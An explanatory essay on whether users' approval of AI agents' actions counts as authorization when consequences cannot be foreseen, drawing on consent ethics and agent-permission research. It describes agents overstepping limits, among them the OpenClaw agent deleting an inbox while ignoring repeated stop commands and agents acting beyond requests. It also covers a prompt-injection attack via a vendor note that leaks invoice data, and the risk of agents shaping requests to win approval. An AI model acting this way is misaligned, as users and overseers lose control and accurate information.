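# Whether a user's approval can authorize an AI agent when the consequences cannot be foreseen

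## What agents ask users to approve, and what users cannot foresee

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or buying things. Most agents ask a person for permission at some point before they act. The person often cannot tell what their approval will lead to, and people who build and study agents disagree about how much such approval should count.

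Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by the loop in which agents work. An agent makes a plan, takes a step, looks at the result, revises the plan, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Anthropic's example is an agent that files travel receipts by transcribing the photos, picking out amounts and vendors, and submitting the claims. If the expense system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent may ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy, a step nobody had written down when the work began. It then revises its plan based on the policy.

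Each action that an agent takes through software is a tool call. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a tool as an operation that an outside service provides, such as reading an email, transferring funds or deleting a file. The agent picks the tool and fills in the details, and the service carries out the operation. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to services. They can discover new tools in the middle of a task, so a user who knew every tool at the start may not know them all later.

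### Three ways of asking

The simplest request is the confirmation prompt, in which the agent asks the user to allow or deny one action just before taking it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the programming agent Claude Code has a Manual mode in which it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on such prompts at least some of the time. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action that fell under a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. A long task can produce dozens of prompts, and users sometimes stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

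With a plan summary, the agent asks for approval at the start of the work. It describes the steps it intends to take, and the user approves, edits or rejects the description. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes a plan, and in ordinary sessions it edits nothing until the user answers. The user can send the plan back, approve it and review each edit, or approve it and switch to auto mode, where a second model reviews the actions instead of the user. The user can therefore approve the strategy and choose who will check the steps with one keypress. In current versions, interactive sessions also start in auto mode by default, so a new user sees far fewer confirmation prompts than the product's older reputation would suggest.

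Staged permission widens an agent's authority in steps, with a check before each step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) proposes a version for tasks where the agent must explore before it can know which plans are feasible. The user first authorizes limited exploration. The agent then searches for an adequate plan within its existing authority and makes a separate request to the user for anything beyond it.

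*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform for scientific computing, sets out three levels that could serve as stages of permission. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", the agent acts, but needs approval for every workflow it submits and for changes outside the user's own project directories. It also needs approval for any write to its own configuration, because that could change its permissions. At "autopilot", it acts without asking. Permission is staged, though, only if someone checks how the agent did at one level before moving it to the next.

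Users can also set standing rules that allow a class of actions, forbid it, or require a confirmation prompt each time.

### Approval and authorization

An approval is an event that software can log, along with the time and the button pressed. Authorization is the authority an agent has to act for a person, and an approval may or may not create it. Zhou and Zhang define an authorization as a delegation of part of the user's authority under stated conditions, and an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the authorization. This definition makes permission part of what an approval is, but it is disputed whether a confirmation still gives permission when the person had no means of telling what would follow.

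Authorization does not always come with an approval prompt, or an approval prompt with authorization. A user who asks an agent to summarize the week's meetings has authorized it to read the calendar without clicking a button. An employee may also click yes to the release of a confidential draft when company policy reserves that decision for someone else. That click does not authorize the agent, because the employee had no such authority to pass on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes a checklist for people who deploy agents, and one item is whether the approval for each high-consequence action lets a non-expert understand what authority they are lending. The word "lending" fits because the user remains the source of the authority.

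An agent's technical ability to act is also separate from the user's authorization. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its programming agent, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. An agent may be able to delete a file without asking, even though the user never authorized the deletion.

The scope of an authorization is the set of actions it covers. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates scope with a user called Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few promotions. Emily loses nothing she wanted, but the agent has overreached by doing more than she asked. Agents in the paper's tests overreached in 19.2% of runs. Whether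 an act was authorized is therefore a separate question from whether it did harm. The harder case is an act that the user approved but that causes harm the user did not foresee.

### Four sources of unforeseen consequences

In an invented example, a small firm sells furniture online and rents its servers and storage from a cloud computing supplier. The owner, who is not an engineer, tells an agent to cut the cloud bill this month. The agent presents a short plan, and the owner approves it. Over the next few days the owner also says yes to the prompts that come up, and four things go wrong.

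Suppose an agent deletes a server that has been idle for weeks, and the server's disk held the firm's only backup. The loss of the backup is a hidden effect, a consequence that someone could have known at the time but that the approval request did not show. The request gave the server's name and monthly cost, and the owner had no reason to ask about the disk. Yan attributes much of this difficulty to vocabulary. Users have to judge consequences such as spending, publishing and deletion, but tools have technical names that do not express them. Reading a tool's description only partly helps, because no central authority verifies that descriptions cover everything a tool does.

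Next the agent moves old customer records into a cheaper storage folder that is closed to the public. Two days later it opens that folder to the public so that the website can load product photos from it without a paid delivery service. Moving records into a closed folder exposes nobody, and the photos were already on the website, but together the changes put the customer records on the open internet. A cumulative effect like this arises only from a combination of steps that are each acceptable alone.

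*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an agent that a user has asked to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the email would contain the raw rows the user had ruled out. Most organizations that deploy agents are poorly placed to catch this. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, most deployments lack a satisfactory answer to whether two individually permitted tools could together disclose more than a task requires, and whether anything limits the combination.

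The furniture firm's third problem arises when the planned move of its order database to a smaller machine fails halfway through the night. The plan doesn't cover this, so the agent improvises and switches the shop to a copy from the previous morning, which lacks a day's orders. This was an undecided step, meaning the agent had not yet chosen it when the owner approved the plan. Zhou and Zhang regard incomplete plans as normal for agents, which may find a resource or pick a different tool only after seeing intermediate results. Different routes to the same goal can involve different data and services, so permission for one route need not extend to another.

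At the end of the month the bill is lower. An account manager at the cloud supplier notices the drop in spending and ends a discount granted as a favour to a growing customer, so the next bill is higher than it was before spending fell. This is an outside reaction, a consequence that depends on what other people or systems do later, because the manager chose to end the discount. If the contract had tied the discount to a minimum spend, losing it would have been a hidden effect, because anyone who read the contract could have predicted it.

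Users miss hidden and cumulative effects because the approval request doesn't show them. The relevant facts, such as what is on a disk or which files are in a folder, already exist when the user decides, so a better request could in principle include them. There is some evidence that this helps. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's proposals on screens with different amounts of information. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, but 24.2% with a screen that restated the user's original restriction, gave the exact action and spelled out the combined consequence. Most of the drop came from the added facts rather than their arrangement. The fuller screen still didn't eliminate unsafe approvals, and a person or program has to inspect the disk before any screen can describe its contents.

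An approval screen cannot show undecided steps or outside reactions because they are not yet settled. The agent has not chosen the step, and the account manager does not know this month what she will decide next month. The agent could list its likely fallbacks, and an experienced buyer might guess that the supplier would react. But a person who approves based on such forecasts accepts a risk, and no one at the time of approval, including the agent's developer, knows for certain how it will turn out.

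The timing of a request for approval can change why the user cannot foresee a consequence. If the agent had stopped after the failed move and asked before it switched databases, the switch would have been a definite proposal, and a good prompt could have mentioned its hidden effect, the missing orders. Asking later therefore turns some unknowable consequences into ones the agent can show the user, but it also means more interruptions. It departs from the usual way of obtaining consent, which *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a discrete, one-shot event, poorly suited to a single task that sets off many smaller actions across several services. No choice of timing would let the agent show the user the supplier's reaction in advance, or help the furniture firm's customers, whose records were exposed and whom nobody asked.

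### The OpenClaw inbox incident

A real case from February 2026 shows a more basic failure. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their email, calendars and other accounts. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, wrote on X that it had begun mass-deleting messages from her inbox (Krebs on Security, 2026). She had told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

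In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, Yue said this routine had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for more, and the instruction to wait was lost. Screenshots show Yue asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing and telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while the deletion commands kept running. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026), a Fortune column, reports that she called it a "rookie mistake" and quotes a conference speaker who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its incident database, reports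 a smaller loss of hundreds of emails.

Yue did not approve the deletions, and she had said in advance that she would want to approve them first. Yan reads the case as proof that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. The remedy is mostly engineering. A check outside the model can block deletion until the user approves, regardless of what the model remembers. Commercial products do not always include such a check. When Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking. They asked why, and it replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

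Suppose OpenClaw had waited and asked Yue to approve one of the commands in her screenshots, which was to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on the agent's keep list. She would have seen a date and a mention of a list that the agent had drawn up itself, but she could not have told from the command whether it would delete a message she needed. If she had said yes, a perfect gate would have let the deletion through because she had approved it. Improving the gate would not resolve whether her approval meant anything.

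There are four competing views on whether a user's approval authorizes the agent when the consequences cannot be foreseen. The first is that a person who knows what act they are approving authorizes it, even if they do not foresee its consequences. The second is that approval gives the agent no authority if the user does not understand what they are agreeing to. The third is that users should stop approving plans they cannot assess and instead authorize the agent to choose its own steps within limits, such as what it may spend, access or delete. The fourth is that a second model should make most of these decisions on the user's behalf, by allowing or blocking the agent's actions.

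## The view that approving the act is enough

People often authorize others to act for them without foreseeing what will happen. A homeowner tells a builder to take out a wall before either of them has seen what is behind it. A client tells a lawyer to sue without knowing how the other side will respond. A patient agrees to an operation although the surgeon can give only the odds of success. If things go badly, they may regret agreeing, but few people would conclude that the builder, lawyer or surgeon acted without permission. According to the first view, approving an AI agent's action works the same way, and it is enough for the user to know what the act is.

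In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill starts with small transactions, such as buying a train ticket, borrowing a library book or taking clothes to the cleaners. She argues that these are acceptable only if everyone takes part willingly and knows the essential features of the transaction. A traveller can know those features of a train journey without foreseeing that the train will be late.

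A stricter standard would invalidate too much consent. Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that valid consent would be impossible if it required people to know every fact about a proposed act that might matter to them, because nobody does. People who join drug trials, for example, agree to take substances whose risks the trial is meant to discover.

### Consent to an act under a description

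O'Neill classes consent as a propositional attitude, a state of mind directed at a statement, like belief or hope. A person consents to an act as described, and the consent does not cover everything connected with the act. Someone may agree to something without agreeing to what it logically implies, because they miss the implication, or to what it is well known to cause, because they don't know of the connection. Philosophers call consent "opaque" for this reason.

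O'Neill's example is Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool where pathologists had kept organs from dead children. Some parents had consented to the removal of tissue but objected that they had never consented to that of organs. O'Neill concludes that the parents were logically right, even though organs consist of tissue. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, O'Neill (2001) adds that agreeing to an act in general is not agreeing to its more specific aspects, and that agreement to a misleading description may not justify the act.

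A longer description does not solve the problem, because there is always more detail to add and people eventually stop taking it in. O'Neill would give people a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw. But people cannot always withdraw. A patient can refuse further chemotherapy but cannot reverse the removal of an appendix. The owner of the furniture firm could have halted the transfer of old customer records halfway through, but could not have recovered a deleted disk.

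Opacity explains how a patient can agree to surgery without agreeing to every result, but it also means that a patient who gets an infection never consented to it. O'Neill concludes that people consent to "rather little", and that consent can therefore justify rather little. Anyone who thinks the surgeon still had full authority to operate needs an account of consent that does not depend on agreeing to results.

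### Consent as a waiver

Neil Manson and O'Neill offer such an account in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). They start from the claims people already have on each other, for example that others not cut them, take their property or reveal their medical records. Consent waives particular claims in a limited way and leaves the rest in force. A patient who consents to surgery waives the claim that this surgeon not cut them, but keeps the claim that the surgeon work competently. If an infection follows, it needs no separate waiver, because the patient's claim was only that the surgeon take proper care to prevent one. A person can therefore authorize an act while knowing little about its results, as long as it is clear which claim they are waiving.

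*The ethics of biobanking*, an article on consent in medical research, uses the example of a camera. The owner has a claim against anyone else using it and the power to make exceptions. She decides who may use it, when and for what purpose, and can lend it on condition that it stays out of the rain. Similarly, a clinician who has permission to take blood for a diagnosis may not use it in a work of art.

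Waivers also help settle which description of an act matters. Millum and Bromwich point out that one could describe a blood test as "doing something to someone's body", or give the speed and bearing of the needle's tip. They argue that the right description tells the patient how the rights between patient and clinician will change. For a blood test, it is that this clinician may put a hypodermic needle into this patient's arm and remove blood, and may do nothing else. An agent asking to delete a server could meet that standard without predicting the consequences, if it stated what it would remove and that the removal was permanent.

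### Agreeing to research that nobody has planned

A biobank stores samples and health data for future medical research. UK Biobank has collected samples from more than 500,000 people, as Marantz notes in *Conditions for informed broad consent*. When a donor gives blood, nobody knows which studies will use it, who will run them or what the risks will be. Asking every donor again before each study is expensive, donors who have moved house are hard to reach, and people who receive many requests may start to agree out of routine. Researchers introduced broad consent to avoid these problems. The donor agrees once to certain kinds of research by certain kinds of researcher, and other bodies can review the individual studies.

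*The ethics of biobanking* reports a logical argument for broad consent, which is that all consent is to types of action. A volunteer in an ordinary trial does not approve everything the staff will do, and does not have to consent again when a new researcher joins. Broad consent is more general, but it still sets limits, unlike blanket consent, which would allow any use by anyone.

In *Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?* (2011), the philosopher Mark Sheehan argues that broad consent can be informed. He holds that broad and specific consent are different kinds of choice, and that each requires different information. A donor who lets a biobank select studies has made a real decision. On this reasoning, the donor needs to know who will select the studies and under what rules, but not the details of a study that doesn't exist yet.

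Critics such as the legal scholar Timothy Caulfield object that broad consent does not let people exercise a continuing right to control their health information. Surveys have also found that many people want some say over their samples after they donate. *The ethics of biobanking* accepts that donors have a right to control their samples but denies that broad consent breaches it. The article describes the right as a power to permit uses in as much or as little detail as the holder wishes. If that is correct, a donor who permits a wide range of studies has exercised the right rather than lost it.

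Broad consent is probably the best precedent for approving an agent's plan while some of its steps are undecided, but it relies on the institution that makes the later choices. O'Neill warns that requests for consent without a trustworthy background may be "ethically bogus and legitimate nothing". She thinks people need simple ways to check that what they agreed to is what happens. A biobank can have a committee review each study before it starts, but nobody reviewed the next step that the furniture firm's agent chose in the middle of the night.

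### Unknown risks and withheld risks

Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, compare two versions of a trial of a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. In the first version, the researcher knows only about A and B, and nobody could have told her about the others. She tells the volunteer about A and B and warns that there may be unknown risks. In the second, she gives him the same information but also knows about C and withholds it. The volunteer understands the same facts in both versions, yet his consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second. Millum and Bromwich infer that the difference lies in the researcher's conduct, because by withholding C she took control of a decision that belonged to the volunteer.

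From this they conclude that the person asking must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. Some accounts are stricter. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022), which applies theories of consent to AI agents, lists having "true and complete" beliefs as one criterion for valid consent. The volunteer in the first version would not meet that criterion, and neither would almost everyone who takes an experimental drug.

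The supplier's decision to end the furniture firm's discount resembles the first version of the trial, because nobody was hiding it from the owner. The owner approved cutting the bill and accepted the risk that other people would respond in unwelcome ways. But the researcher in the first version warned of unknown risks, and an agent that presents a saving as certain does not. If the agent had found messages showing that the supplier usually ends discounts when spending falls, the case would resemble the second version.

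The case of the deleted backup is more difficult. Suppose the agent had checked the firm's backups earlier in the task, found that the only copy was on the idle server's disk, and then asked to delete the server without mentioning the backup. If an agent "knows" what it has already retrieved, this request fails the test, and the owner's approval is invalid even though the owner fully understood the request.

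Now suppose the agent never looked at the disk. Millum and Bromwich consider a researcher who is negligently ignorant of well-known risks. They find fault with her disclosure, but they do not think she invalidates the volunteer's consent by controlling his decision, because she knows no more about the risks than he does. By the same reasoning, an agent would keep its authority to delete the server if it never looked at the disk, but lose it if it looked and said nothing. This is awkward, because a developer could make approvals less likely to be invalidated by having the agent inspect less.

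Another way to deal with the backup is to ask what act the owner approved. Millum and Bromwich describe a patient, Vincent, whose doctor asks whether she may insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the thin needle used for a blood test. The doctor uses a much wider one, which he would have refused if he had known. If Vincent took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he consented to the wide one. If he took it to mean a hypodermic needle while the doctor meant the wide one, they failed to communicate, and he did not validly consent to either.

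The word "server" can cause the same confusion. An engineer may take "delete the server" to include the disk and everything on it. The furniture firm's owner may have taken it to mean that the firm would stop paying for a machine it no longer used. In that case the agent carried out an act the owner had not approved. Hidden effects are therefore a problem even for someone who accepts the first view, because that view requires the user to know what the act is. Whether the owner knew depends on how the owner understood the request, which the button press does not show.

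### How far an approval extends

Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, looks for the principle that determines which actions a person permits by consenting. He objects to the view that people permit exactly what they privately intend to permit. Woodard illustrates this objection in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*. She imagines telling a guest to bring their dog to her summer home, believing that the dog is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. The guest may still bring the dog, even if Woodard privately meant to exclude Labradors, because the public meaning of her words overrides her private intention.

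Dougherty's alternative is the Due Diligence Principle, which Ichikawa (2022) sets out in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. Under this principle, an act falls within the scope of someone's consent only if the evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that they meant to permit it. This must hold for the evidence the other person already has and for the evidence they would have after making the inquiries they ought to make. How much evidence is needed depends partly on the consequences of a misunderstanding. For example, if a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, the doctor should take extra steps to find out whether the patient means to agree.

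This principle gives a better answer about the backup. Deletion is permanent, and the agent could have checked the disk before asking. If it had known that the disk held the firm's only backup, it could not reasonably have interpreted the owner's approval as permission to delete it. The deletion was therefore outside the scope of the approval whether the agent had found the backup and kept quiet or had never looked, so the agent's developer gains nothing by having it inspect less.

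Ichikawa objects that the principle treats a failure to check for consent as a lack of consent. Suppose the doctor looks into how the patient speaks and concludes that the patient did mean to agree to a biopsy. Under Dougherty's principle, the patient's consent covered the biopsy only once the doctor had investigated, although the patient had done nothing more. Ichikawa thinks it more natural to say that the patient had consented all along. A doctor who went ahead without checking would have been careless but would not have committed assault.

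One could likewise say that the server's owner authorized the deletion and that the agent's failure to check the disk was a separate fault. But there is less reason to think so here than in Ichikawa's examples, where the person did mean to permit the act, because the furniture firm's owner never meant to permit the loss of the backup. On either account, the agent should have checked the disk before deleting anything.

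### "Do whatever you think best"

If people can consent to types of action, a user seems able to authorize anything by approving "whatever you think best". The owner's instruction to cut the cloud bill was almost that open. The usual reply is that even a vague permission has limits, set by its purpose and a reasonable reading of its words. An instruction to cut the bill covers switching off idle machines, but nobody would reasonably read it as permission to put customer records on the open internet to save the cost of a delivery service.

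The waiver account adds that people can waive only their own claims, a limit that holds however the approval is interpreted. The furniture firm's customers had claims to the privacy of their records, and the owner could not waive those by approving the agent's plan, whatever its wording.

For a human contractor, purpose and reasonable interpretation usually set workable limits. A builder given broad discretion knows from experience which decisions clients leave to builders, and can see what a step will result in before taking it. An agent may not see this. When the furniture firm's agent opened the storage folder to the public, the step considered alone served its purpose. The agent would have had to connect it with the transfer of records two days earlier to recognize that it was outside the owner's approval.

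The agent also has to interpret what the user has permitted. It can get this wrong even in simple cases, as when the Claude chatbot inferred permission to create an email draft. A user can dispute such an interpretation, but only after the agent has acted.

Woodard doubts that Dougherty's principle gives enough guidance even to people. To apply it, they must weigh conventions, context, past dealings, personality and the burden of finding out more, and they will often disagree about which interpretation is reasonable. Philosophers avoid much of this difficulty in their examples by stipulating the facts.

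The failed database move was a messier case. The owner might reasonably have accepted a copy from the previous morning to keep the shop open, or preferred to close the shop until someone could recover the day's orders. Nothing in the plan showed which the owner would prefer. Under Dougherty's principle, the approval therefore did not cover switching to the old copy, and the agent should have woken the owner to ask.

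## The view that approval without understanding is empty

Suppose the agent had woken the owner of the furniture firm to ask whether to restore the order database from the latest snapshot, and the owner, not knowing what a snapshot is, had said yes. According to the second view, that approval would give the agent no authority. The owner would not have decided to give up a day's orders, because nothing in the request indicated that orders could be lost.

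The argument for this view starts from why an agent should ask for approval at all. An agent may know more about databases than the owner does, just as a surgeon knows more about surgery than a patient. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on informed consent gives the usual reasons for letting the patient decide anyway: patients are typically the best judges of their own good, and adults are entitled to govern their own lives. Both reasons assume that the person can connect the question with something they care about. The owner knows better than any agent what a day's orders are worth to the firm, but cannot use that knowledge to answer a question about database snapshots.

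### Faden and Beauchamp's conditions

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) set out an influential version of this standard. They argue that "informed consent" has two meanings. In hospitals and courts, it often means consent that satisfies the rules, such as a signature on the correct form. The other meaning is an autonomous authorization, and they give its conditions in the chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*. The person must intentionally authorize someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others.

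Consent can meet either standard without meeting the other. In one of their examples, a 19-year-old named Carol gives a kidney to her twin after long discussions with doctors and friends. She has authorized the operation, but her consent has no legal effect because people in her state cannot legally consent to surgery until they are 21. Under a North Carolina statute they cite, by contrast, a signed form counts as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not. Likewise, an agent's log of approvals is evidence only that the user satisfied the software's rule.

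Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish authorizing an act from submitting to it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal does not give permission for it, and a patient may submit to a doctor's orders in the same way. Someone who authorizes an act uses their own right or power to give another person the right to do it, and takes on some responsibility for the results. They must understand that they are doing this. That responsibility is perhaps the best reason for a demanding standard. If approving makes the user partly answerable for what the agent does, it seems unfair to count a yes from someone who did not know what they were taking on.

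An approval click can fail any of these conditions. It is unintentional if a prompt appears while the user is typing and the Enter key accepts it. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish understanding that one is authorizing something from understanding what one is authorizing, and a user can lack either. A user who thinks the button closes a window doesn't know that clicking it authorizes anything. The owner who approved the snapshot knew that the agent was requesting permission, but didn't understand what the approval would authorize.

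Approval may not be free from control even though the user can usually refuse. The agent writes the request, and a user without technical knowledge often has no other source of information. An agent that leaves out a risk it has found steers the answer, like the researcher who kept quiet about a drug's risk. Other people can also add pressure. An employee whose manager counts completed tasks has a reason to approve the request so the agent can continue, whatever the request contains.

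### Asking again as new uses arise

Critics of broad consent, in which biobank donors agree once to whole kinds of future research, apply a similar standard. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, argue that broad consent cannot be meaningfully informed because donors have no single procedure with a fixed duration and end point to consider. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* (2021) also cites research suggesting that people's initial preferences do not reliably predict their long-term opinions. According to Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Consent*, Sweden's Data Inspection Board temporarily suspended the biobank LifeGene in 2013, although many participants had already given broad consent. The board judged that the consent did not describe the research in a way that forthcoming rules would accept.

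The critics' main alternative is dynamic consent, which Kaye and colleagues helped to develop. Donors use a website or app to choose which kinds of research they will allow, and they can change their choices later. The software attaches these choices to the data in machine-readable form, so a laboratory that receives the data also receives the conditions. If a donor's existing choices do not cover a new study, the biobank can ask the donor about it. The donor can refuse that study without leaving the biobank.

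An agent that worked this way would ask the user again whenever the task required something the user had not considered, such as switching to an old copy of the database. But someone has to decide when a step is new enough to ask about. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* (2017) raises this problem for research, and *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025) raises it for agents. In Apeiron's example, a user lets an agent send meeting invitations and pass that permission on to other agents, and then someone unwelcome gets an invitation. It is unclear whether the user has given up the right to decide who attends.

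Dynamic consent also takes money and effort. Kaye and colleagues acknowledge that biobanks must install the system, train staff and write material for donors, and that it may exclude people without internet access. Phuyal, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data*, add that it is hard to pass a withdrawal on to everyone who already holds the data. European data protection law gives little guidance on what to do when someone has already used the data to train a model. The European Union is also moving towards having public bodies approve many large-scale uses of health data, which reduces the role of individual consent. Major obligations under this approach start in 2029.

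Repeated requests also lead people to agree routinely, which broad consent was meant to avoid. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, warn that such consent may no longer be sufficiently informed. Kaye and colleagues reply that donors who dislike frequent requests can still choose broad consent. That reply is hard to reconcile with their original criticism of broad consent. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, point out that if broad consent is too uninformed to be valid, a biobank must not accept it even from donors who want to give it.

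Bruns and Winkler also doubt that more choices make people more autonomous. They imagine a donor who allows one study and rejects another on a whim, or because he pressed "Reject" by accident. A system that asks about every study treats these answers the same as considered ones. Biobanks could instead tell donors about each study and let them withdraw, without asking for new consent each time. For agents, though, this works only if the user can object before a step becomes irreversible.

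Evidence from dynamic consent partly supports each side. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, studied 18,212 people in an Australian genetic screening project. Only 23.5% answered optional questions about future research, and the rest gave broad consent. Most of those who skipped the questions had never opened the page, so the low response rate may not mean that most people don't want detailed choices. Of 86 people who were shown the same questions while signing up, 87.2% answered them.

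A single yes would also have hidden differences in people's answers. Among those who responded, 78.2% would share their data with universities but only 33.7% with commercial organizations. Few people later changed their answers. Most changes on the project's website came within an hour of the first choice, with another burst in the week after people received their test results. A settings page that users may visit at any time is therefore a poor substitute for asking them when something has changed.

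### Unpredictable systems and weakening overseers

AI makes it harder for users to understand in advance what they are approving. In *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* (2018), which the IEEE Computer Society summarizes, Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg argue that AI systems undermine "notice and choice", the arrangement in which a company describes what it will do with personal data and the user accepts or declines. The systems do so, they argue, by finding unforeseeable connections in data and generating new uses for it. Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg regard this unpredictability as a feature of AI rather than a defect that developers will remove. They also warn that AI systems can draw personal information out of people in unexpected and even manipulative ways.

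Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg write about personal data, but much of their argument also applies to agents, since no notice can describe steps an agent has not yet chosen. They add that connected devices may collect data about people who have no direct relationship with the system. The furniture firm's customers were in that position. They think better automated notices may help somewhat, but that the goal should be a partnership with continual consent.

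Continual consent works only if the person remains able to judge what the system proposes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down this ability. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in *Ironies of automation* (1983) that as an automated system does more, its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on. The operator then has to step in during rare emergencies, with less practice than someone who did the job every day.

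Agents add to the difficulty because users must pursue their own goals while judging each action and anticipating its effects, and an agent can produce steps faster than they can review them. Users fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Handing over the work also gives them less practice at it, and beginners may never acquire the skill. The furniture firm's owner could approve changes to the cloud account for a year and understand it no better than before.

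Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and use them in training. If tired users approve confident, simplified plans more readily, training can push agents towards writing such plans. Training would then have shaped the request to obtain a yes, even if no developer intended it, and this would threaten Faden and Beauchamp's condition of freedom from control as well as their condition of understanding.

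The evidence for a lasting decline is still limited. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from users' own accounts of losing focus, and they present the training loop as a risk rather than something they have observed. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user is supposed to authorize. Following a plan while the agent carries it out is harder than judging a web page.

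The proposed remedies fall into six groups. Some add friction at important moments, for example by asking users to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to state what assumption their approval rests on. Others ration the user's attention by limiting which actions need approval and grouping related changes for review. The remedies also include monitoring whether oversight is working, for instance by planting known errors to see if the reviewer catches them, and training that includes regular practice at the task without AI. Organizations can also schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and design the role so that the person who approves an action does not benefit from it.

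These measures suit a company with several trained reviewers better than a shop owner working alone, who has nobody to rotate with and gains directly from a lower bill. Some have drawbacks even in a large company. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Practice without AI also uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

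### Whether the standard voids too much

If consent requires understanding, much medical consent may be invalid. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of what trial participants understood. It found that 75.8% knew they could withdraw at any time and 67.0% understood the potential risks and side effects. Only 54.9% could name at least one risk, and only 52.1% understood randomization, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment. Understanding had not improved in 30 years.

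These figures probably understate what people knew when they agreed, since some participants were questioned months or years later. But misunderstanding also appears soon after consent. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of US cancer patients who, according to Tam and colleagues, had consented no more than two weeks earlier. Of these patients, 29% wrongly believed that researchers had already proved the trial treatment to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure.

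Few researchers have responded by stopping trials. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel of experts who agreed on the facts that biobank donors must understand for their consent to be valid. The panel then learned that a third of potential donors did not understand at least one of these facts, even after review and retesting. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to turn away people who did not understand them. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the usual standard is wrong and that people must understand that they are being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what act they are consenting to, but not necessarily its risks.

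Even this lower standard would exclude many participants. Tam and colleagues found that about a quarter did not understand that taking part was voluntary, so they did not know they could refuse. Widespread misunderstanding may therefore show that researchers explain trials badly, and does not by itself show that Faden and Beauchamp ask too much. *Building a Digital Health Research Platform to Enable Recruitment, Enrollment, Data Collection* (2025) reports that over 95% of participants in a large US research program grasped basic points, including their right to withdraw, after going through electronic consent modules. But the program could use the same explanation for hundreds of thousands of people, while an agent may have to explain a new plan each time.

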